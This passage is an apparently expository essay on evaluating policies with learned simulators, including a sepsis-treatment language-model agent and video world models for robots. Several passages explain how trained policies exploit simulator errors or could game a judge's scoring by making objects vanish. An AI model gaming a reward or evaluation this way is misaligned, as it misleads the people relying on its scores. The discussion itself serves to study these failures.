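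In the records, however, 77% of treated patients survive and only 58% of untreated ones, because the doctors mostly treated patients who were already likely to survive. Half of all patients received the drug, so each treated patient has a weight of 2, and 10,000 records have an effective sample size of about 5,000. The estimate for "treat everyone" is 0.77 with a standard error of 0.006, so a harmful drug appears to save lives. A model fitted to these records has the same error, and testing it on held-out records can't reveal the error because the same doctors chose the treatments in them.

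*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a test on a sepsis simulator, where researchers could run the new policy and see its true results. Importance weighting and a fitted model both rated the policy too highly, and it performed poorly when they ran it. The paper suggests that the fitted model extrapolated badly, and stresses that clinicians don't choose treatments at random.

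### A sepsis agent trained in a clinical simulator

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan et al., 2026) uses this kind of evaluation for a language model that recommends sepsis treatments. The data came from 20,092 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. Every four hours, the agent sees the patient's condition and chooses one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The simulator is a neural network, fitted to the records, that predicts the patient's response. The four-billion-parameter agent first learned from examples written by GPT-4.1 and was then trained with GRPO inside this simulator.

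The published example of the agent's reasoning shows how unreliable the simulator can be. For a 76-year-old man with a platelet count of 151, the simulator predicted that four hours later the count would be 59 with a low dose of fluid, 220 with a medium dose and 180 with a very high dose. The agent chose the very high dose, which had the best predicted blood pressure and lactate, a sign of how well blood is reaching the tissues. The simulator then produced a lactate level of 1.8 instead of the predicted 1.3, and an impossible negative value for a liver enzyme. At hour 48 the agent was still prescribing very high doses, although it described the patient as stable. One case can't show how common this is, but choosing among such noisy predictions risks the winner's curse.

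Wu and colleagues split the stays into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 7:2:1, and scored policies on 725 test stays. Using held-out stays prevents the most obvious error, which is scoring a policy on the records that shaped it. They estimated each policy's value with a doubly robust estimator and two forms of self-normalised weighting, one with a single weight for the whole stay and one with a separate weight for each step.

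| Policy | Doubly robust | Whole-stay weights | Per-step weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 5.06 | 5.27 | 10.82 |
| WD3QNE, an earlier reinforcement-learning method | 8.72 | 12.07 | 23.20 |
| Language model before training | 7.79 | 7.34 | 18.76 |
| After learning from examples | 8.99 | 6.81 | 19.61 |
| After training in the simulator | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 |

The agent's scores are much higher than the clinicians', and most of its gain with whole-stay weights came from training in the simulator, but the size of the gain is a reason for caution. In training, the agent received a reward of 15 when a patient survived and −15 when a patient died. About a third of the patients in the full data set died within 90 days, so survival alone would give an average score of about 5.1, close to the clinicians' first two scores. If survival explains most of the agent's score too, its 11.14 would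 mean that changing the doses of two treatments cut mortality from about 33% to 13%.

The paper reports no effective sample sizes or confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance. Stays last about 12 steps on average. If the agent always made a single fixed choice and clinicians agreed with it 80% of the time, independently at each step, about 50 of the 725 stays would match it throughout. With 50% agreement, probably none would. Returns of 15 and −15 at this death rate have a standard deviation of about 14, so an effective sample size of 10 would give a standard error of about 4.5, compared with the agent's lead of 5.9 over the clinicians with whole-stay weights.

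The weights also require action probabilities for both policies. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, notes that the accuracy of such evaluations depends critically on how well analysts estimate the behaviour policy. Wu and colleagues don't explain how they estimated either the clinicians' probabilities or the agent's. The agent's probabilities are hard to compute because it writes out its reasoning before acting, and many lines of reasoning can lead to the same dose.

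A further problem with the per-step scores is that different lengths of stay can inflate them, even when the target is the clinicians' own policy. Every action ratio should then be 1, yet clinicians score 10.82 with per-step weights and 5.27 with whole-stay weights. The per-step formula divides each step's rewards by the total weight of the patients still in the data at that step. Suppose two patients survive, one leaving at step 6 and the other at step 12, and each earns 15 at the end. Without discounting, the formula gives 15/2 + 15/1 = 22.5, although each patient's return is only 15.

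Wu and colleagues also checked the agent's choices against medical rules, a method that doesn't require importance weights. The choices followed the guidelines 97.95% of the time, compared with 94.76% for clinicians, but the agent had been trained with a penalty for violations. In a separate check for extreme doses, which wasn't used in training, 0.08% of the agent's choices were severe underdoses and 0.14% were severe overdoses, compared with 0.35% and 0.19% for clinicians. These checks can catch some dangerous recommendations, but they don't measure whether more patients would survive.

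The simulator and the evaluation rely on the same 42 recorded variables. Doctors may also respond to things they see at the bedside, or to a family's decision to end intensive treatment, and the study doesn't test how much such unrecorded factors could change its results. The agent again scored higher than the clinicians on 2,862 stays from MIMIC-III, an older version of the database. With whole-stay weights, the agent scored 11.50 and the clinicians 5.77. This makes the result less likely to depend on the particular 725 test stays, but the older records can leave out the same factors.

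## Using a learned simulator as a test bench

Unlike clinicians with a new treatment policy, robotics researchers can usually run a new policy a few dozen times on a real robot. They can't run it thousands of times, so some now use learned video simulators as test benches. They run existing policies in the simulator and compare the results with those of real trials. If the results agree, they use the simulator to evaluate policies that nobody has run on a robot. In 2025, for instance, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team evaluated its policies in a simulator based on the Veo video model.

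A simulator may be accurate in three ways. It may rank policies correctly, which is enough for choosing the best of several finished policies. It may predict success rates correctly, which an engineer needs to decide whether a robot is reliable enough to deploy. It may also show correctly whether further training inside it has improved a policy. Most studies report how well the simulator's rankings and relative scores agree with real results, but engineers who train policies in the simulator rely on it to show the effect of training.

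### Measuring agreement

Suppose three policies succeed in 70%, 50% and 40% of real trials, and in 80%, 50% and 60% of simulated ones. The simulator ranks the best policy first but reverses the order of the other two.

The *Pearson correlation* measures how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line. With x for the real scores and y for the simulated ones, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, it is

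r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ (x − x̄)² · Σ (y − ȳ)² )

The formula gives 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0.79 for the three policies. *Spearman's rank correlation* applies the same formula to the policies' ranks in the two orderings, and gives 0.5.

The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) also takes into account how much each mistake in the order matters. For each policy i, it looks at the policies that the simulator places on the wrong side of i and takes the largest real difference in success rate. It then averages over the N policies:

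MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |J(π_i) − J(π_j)|, where j runs over the policies whose order relative to i is wrong

A policy with no such mistakes counts as zero, and a lower MMRV is better. In the example, the values are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, so the MMRV is 0.067.

None of these three measures would change if the simulator scored every policy 20 percentage points too high, so they can't detect a constant bias. They also can't detect when the simulator shrinks the differences between policies. If policies with real success rates of 20%, 40% and 60% scored 50%, 60% and 70%, the correlation would be 1 and the MMRV 0. Yet the simulator would overstate the worst policy's success rate by 30 points, and a real improvement of 20 points would look like 10.

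### Comparisons with other environments

In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) describe an early system of this kind, now known as WorldGym. They trained one video model on recordings from several robots and on data from the LIBERO physics simulator, then compared policies' scores in the video model with their success rates in LIBERO. The video model ranked the policies in the same order as LIBERO but did not reproduce their success rates. Its scores were too low for actions like those in its training data and too high for unfamiliar ones.

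This bias favours the policies that need the most checking. Suppose a familiar policy really succeeds 60% of the time but scores 10 points too low, and an unfamiliar one succeeds 45% of the time but scores 10 points too high. The simulator then ranks the worse policy higher, 55% to 50%. The simulated ranking matched the real one in WorldGym's tests, but a match would be less likely for a policy that a search had moved far from the training data.

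Two studies compared simulated results with those of real robots. Both took their policies from RoboArena, a public benchmark in which different laboratories run the same general-purpose robot policies. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye et al., 2026) started each simulated run from the first camera images of a real RoboArena trial and let the policy act for 30 seconds. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) tested a simulator called HF-WM. The last interval in the table is calculated from the published correlation and the number of policies.

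| | RoboWorld | HF-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 8 | 6 |
| Simulated runs | 4,186 | 540 (90 per policy) |
| Source of the actions | The policy, reacting to simulated images | A given sequence of the policy's actions |
| Judge of the videos | GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 5 | GPT-5, success or failure |
| Pearson correlation | 0.989 | 0.983 |
| Other measure | Rank correlation 0.970 | MMRV 0.002 |
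| Approximate 95% interval for the Pearson correlation | 0.94 to 0.998 | 0.85 to 0.998 |

The two results are hard to compare because the actions come from different sources. HF-WM receives the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, apparently taken from the matching real session. The policy never sees the simulated images, so it can't react to them. This is a good test of whether the simulator predicts the result of given actions. But if someone has to run the robot to get the actions, the real result is already known, and the simulator saves no trials. RoboWorld needs only a starting image, so it comes closer to replacing a trial.

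An MMRV of 0.002 is about as small as a non-zero value can be with 90 sessions per policy. It would result, for example, if the simulator gave equal scores to two policies that differed by one success in reality. Because the simulated and real results come from matched sessions, the same chance variation may affect both. A success rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points after 90 trials, so another 90 sessions could put two similar policies in a different order.

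*PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.99, for a video model trained on 30,110 hours of robot demonstrations. This is the correlation between policies' success rates in the model and in LIBERO, so it doesn't account for differences between LIBERO and a real robot. If LIBERO's own correlation with reality were 0.8 for the same policies, PrimeSim's correlation with reality could be anywhere from about 0.71 to 0.88.

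### How little a few policies can establish

The usual confidence interval for a correlation r uses Ronald Fisher's approximation, which converts r to ½ · ln((1+r)/(1−r)). The converted value has a standard error of about 1/√(n−3) for n policies. For HF-WM, r = 0.983 converts to 2.38, with a standard error of 0.58. The 95% interval therefore runs from 1.25 to 3.51, which corresponds to correlations from 0.85 to 0.998.

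More simulated runs would make each policy's score more precise, but RoboWorld's 4,186 runs still give only eight data points, one per policy. The interval also treats the policies as a random sample from a larger population, whereas Jeon and colleagues used the eight that were publicly available. It can't be used to draw conclusions about policies of a different kind.

The correlation between simulated and real success rates also depends on how much the policies differ. Suppose the simulator's errors in success rate have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and are unrelated to the policies' real success rates. If the real rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is about 0.97. If their standard deviation is only 5 points, as it might be for successive versions of one policy, the correlation falls to about 0.71. The figures from RoboArena therefore don't show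 that a simulator can pick the best version from a single training run.

Jeon and colleagues also tested their simulator on scenes where real trials would be difficult. They used an image editor to turn ordinary starting images into scenes such as spacecraft cabins, mine tunnels and disaster sites, which gave 746 usable starting points. The policies' scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with their RoboArena results, which came from the benchmark's ordinary scenes because nobody had run the robots in a spacecraft or a mine. The test therefore shows that the order of the policies changed little when the scenery did, but not how well the policies would work in such places.

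### Errors made by the judge

A video simulator produces only images, so a separate judge has to decide whether the task succeeded. In RoboWorld and HF-WM, all the policy scores came from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The judge makes its own errors, which can change the policies' ranking.

Suppose a judge correctly passes 90% of real successes. One policy succeeds half the time, and the judge wrongly passes 5% of its failures, so its score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 0.48. Another succeeds 40% of the time, but its failures end close to the goal and the judge passes 25% of them. Its score is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.51, so the worse policy scores higher. If the judge had the same error rates on both policies, their scores would be closer together than their success rates but in the same order.

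Quevedo and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge on videos with known outcomes and found that it rarely labeled a failure as a success. But those videos came from LIBERO and a real robot, and generated videos contain faults that those don't. For example, an object may vanish while the gripper is holding it. A judge that can only answer "success" or "failure" will then count the simulator's mistake as the policy's failure.

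RoboWorld's scale from 0 to 5 reduces this problem by giving credit for progress before the video goes wrong. The judge measures progress with the two fixed cameras and uses the camera on the robot's wrist, where most faults appear, only to detect simulator errors. Replacing the scale with a plain success rate lowered the rank correlation from 0.970 to 0.922. With eight policies, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect order lowers the correlation by 0.024, so this drop amounts to roughly two more swaps. Letting the judge use the wrist camera to decide on success lowered the rank correlation to 0.862. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge lowered the Pearson correlation from 0.989 to 0.944.

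The same scale would make a poor reward for training. It gives 3 points when the simulator fails as the robot touches the object, but only 2 when the robot approaches the object without touching it. A policy trained on this scale could therefore raise its score by learning movements that make the object disappear. The existing policies had never been trained on it, so their training did not reward such movements.

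Simulators can also make failures look like successes before any judge sees the video. Tu and colleagues tested video models on 100 successful and 100 failed robot runs. They used a separate network to infer the robot's actions from each generated video, then compared these with the actions the model had been given. For six existing models, the error was between 1% and 60% higher on the failed runs than on the successful ones. They attribute this to training data made up mostly of successes, which leads models to generate futures that resemble success. They trained HF-WM further on altered actions, such as a gripper opening too early, and its error was about 2% higher on the failed runs.

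### From existing policies to trained ones

Davies and colleagues argue that, because PrimeSim's success rates predict those in LIBERO, engineers can train a policy inside PrimeSim and then use it on a real robot. They also report using the model to train policies. But the correlation alone doesn't justify going from ranking policies to training them, because it describes policies that nobody had selected for scoring well in PrimeSim.

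The running example shows how large the gap can be. In the log used earlier to follow repeated updates, B1 succeeded three times in five tries, three other rare actions succeeded twice each, and the remaining six succeeded once each. The fitted model gives the ten rare actions an average success rate of 0.3, which happens to be correct. Suppose six policies take A with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and otherwise choose evenly among the rare actions. The model gives them values from 0.40 to 0.50, all of which are correct.

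On these six policies, the model has a correlation of 1, an MMRV of 0 and no bias, because its errors on the individual rare actions cancel when a policy spreads its choices evenly. A search in the same model still returns "always take B1", which has a simulated value of 0.6 but a real value of 0.3, lower than that of any of the six. The model's error on B1 doesn't cancel here because the policy takes no other action.

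The comparison is still useful. A simulator that ranks existing policies badly is probably a poor place to train new ones, so a low correlation is a reason to reject it. A high correlation is good evidence that the simulator will also rank further policies from the same source well, such as the next general-purpose policy that another laboratory trains on real demonstrations. The evidence is weakest for policies that engineers trained or chose using this simulator's scores.

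Engineers who train in simulators can reasonably reply that they don't rely on the original comparison. They periodically run the new policy on the robot and refit the simulator on the results before training further. In the experiments with WoVR, simulated and reference success rates agreed more closely after such a refit. But each check on the robot is evidence only about the policy they ran, and further training can change that policy. Each check also needs enough trials. With twenty trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the check can reveal a collapse but not the start of a slow decline.

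A more direct test would be to save several versions of a policy while training it in the simulator, then run each one in the simulator and on the robot. If the simulated scores kept rising after the real ones had levelled off, the engineers would know roughly when to stop training. Versions from one run are often similar, so telling them apart takes many real trials. Paired trials like those in SureSim could reduce the number, provided the simulator still predicted which trials would fail.

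### An audit of a simulator for a walking robot

Engineers also have to choose among simulators. They usually compare prediction error on recorded data, since training a policy in every candidate would take too long. But a simulator with lower prediction error may produce worse policies. Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this problem *objective mismatch* in 2020, because the model is trained to predict accurately while the engineer wants a good policy.

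*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines the problem in detail for the Robotic World Model (RWM), a published simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. RWM predicts 45 measurements of the robot's body, such as joint angles and speeds, 50 times a second, and policies train in it on rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds. A follow-up, RWM-U, uses five predictors and subtracts their disagreement from the reward, as MOPO does. Singh rebuilt the model and checked that its outputs, training losses and gradients exactly matched those of the published code.

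RWM trains on its own predictions, eight steps at a time. Singh compared this with *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts every step from the true previous state. The audit also measured how well the model worked with the smallest 30% of its weights set to zero. The "skill" in the table is the model's advantage over a forecast that nothing will change.

| Steps predicted | 1 | 24 | 100 | 368 |
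|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with teacher forcing, relative to training on its own predictions | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Skill kept after removing 30% of the weights | 90% | 83% | 39% | −41% |

An engineer who compared models only by one-step error would have chosen teacher forcing and accepted the smaller model. Both choices were bad for rollouts as long as the ones policies use. Across 57 trained models, those with lower one-step error tended to have higher error at 100 steps. Error over eight steps predicted error in long rollouts much better.

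The reason is how the model's errors change as it runs. In models trained to predict a single step, a small error grew at a rate that would multiply it by about 3.4 over two seconds. In models trained on eight steps of their own predictions, it shrank to about 42% of its original size. The published model is an exception because its predictions are good even though small errors grow. Its developers trained it on far more data than they released.

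### Uncertainty with the right order and the wrong size

Pessimism depends on knowing where the model is likely to be wrong. In the published version of RWM-U, disagreement among the predictors had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the errors at 100 steps. Part of that correlation arises because errors grow along any rollout, so even a step counter would rank them fairly well. When Singh compared errors at the same depth within the same rollout, the correlation was 0.42.

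The disagreement was far too small relative to the model's errors. If a model estimates its uncertainty correctly and its errors are normally distributed, 68% of outcomes fall within one predicted standard deviation. At 100 steps, only 4.6% did. The figure could be even lower on new recordings, since the published model may have been trained on the ones used in this test.

The five predictors share most of their network, so they tend to make the same errors. The published code also feeds their average prediction back to all of them after every step, which keeps their predictions from diverging. Letting each predictor continue from its own predictions raised the share of outcomes within one standard deviation from 4.6% to 33%.

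Singh found that disagreement was too small by a factor of 6.6 one step ahead and by a factor of 31 at 100 steps. Increasing the penalty's weight λ would correct a constant factor, but a single λ that is right early in the rollout is much too weak later, when the policy is more likely to have reached states the model predicts badly.

### Better predictions and worse policies

Singh first trained policies in three simulators fitted to the released recordings, which cover 200 seconds of walking without a fall. At most 0.2% of imagined episodes in those simulators ended in a fall. To test the policies, Singh built a model of the robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They fell in every episode there, while the developers' own walking policy fell in only one of 80. Singh's policies had moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers'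 policy, which Singh describes as model exploitation. The fitted simulators had no uncertainty penalty and very little training data, so the result doesn't show that a simulator trained at the published scale would fail the same way.

Adding data and a penalty led to a different failure, caused by too much pessimism rather than an error in the policy's favour. Singh trained a simulator with five predictors on six million steps from the physics model. As a policy trained in this simulator, the imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to one. The predictors disagreed so much that the penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each episode immediately.

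One experiment started from the published simulator, in which policies learn to walk. Singh made 18 copies, trained each briefly on data from the physics model, and then trained two or three policies in each copy. A copy counted as a failure if most of its policies had a walking score below 0.15. Standing still scores 0.07, and the developers' policy scores 0.94. Policies trained in the original simulator scored about 0.6.

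All 18 copies predicted the physics model better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them failed. Twenty training steps at the original learning rate were enough to cause failure. Choosing the three copies with the lowest one-step error would have produced policies that scored about 0.07 on average, no better than standing still.

Only two of the 18 copies had a lower error than the original at 100 steps, the length of the rollouts used for policy training. This makes the result less surprising but doesn't fully explain it. Error at 100 steps had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with the walking scores, and the interval, from −0.34 to 0.65, is too wide to show whether that error is a useful guide to them.

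Singh suggests that the uncertainty penalty may be responsible again. Disagreement among the predictors rose in most of the copies, which would increase the penalty on walking while a policy is being trained. Nobody has tested this explanation. Whatever the cause, the experiment shows that refitting a simulator can make it more accurate on new data but worse for training, so engineers need to test the policies again after each refit.

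The audit has important limits. Singh is an independent researcher who did most of the work on a 2017 laptop, and no other group has reproduced the results. The physics model was home-built, and no policy ran on a real robot. Policies trained for only 500 updates, and even those trained in the original simulator fell in about a third of episodes. All the copies derive from one simulator, and Singh chose amounts of training close to the point where policies stopped walking. The main statistical tests were inconclusive about whether other checks ranked the simulators better than short-range prediction error did.

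A check that takes less compute did better in a secondary test. Singh ran the developers' walking policy inside each copy and measured how well it followed its commands and how much the predictors disagreed. These two measures had rank correlations of about 0.8 with the walking scores of the policies trained there. Short-range prediction error ranked the copies partly in reverse order. The check requires a policy that already works, which a team building its first simulator may not have. It may also measure only how far each copy has moved from the original simulator, so it needs testing on simulators that have a different origin.
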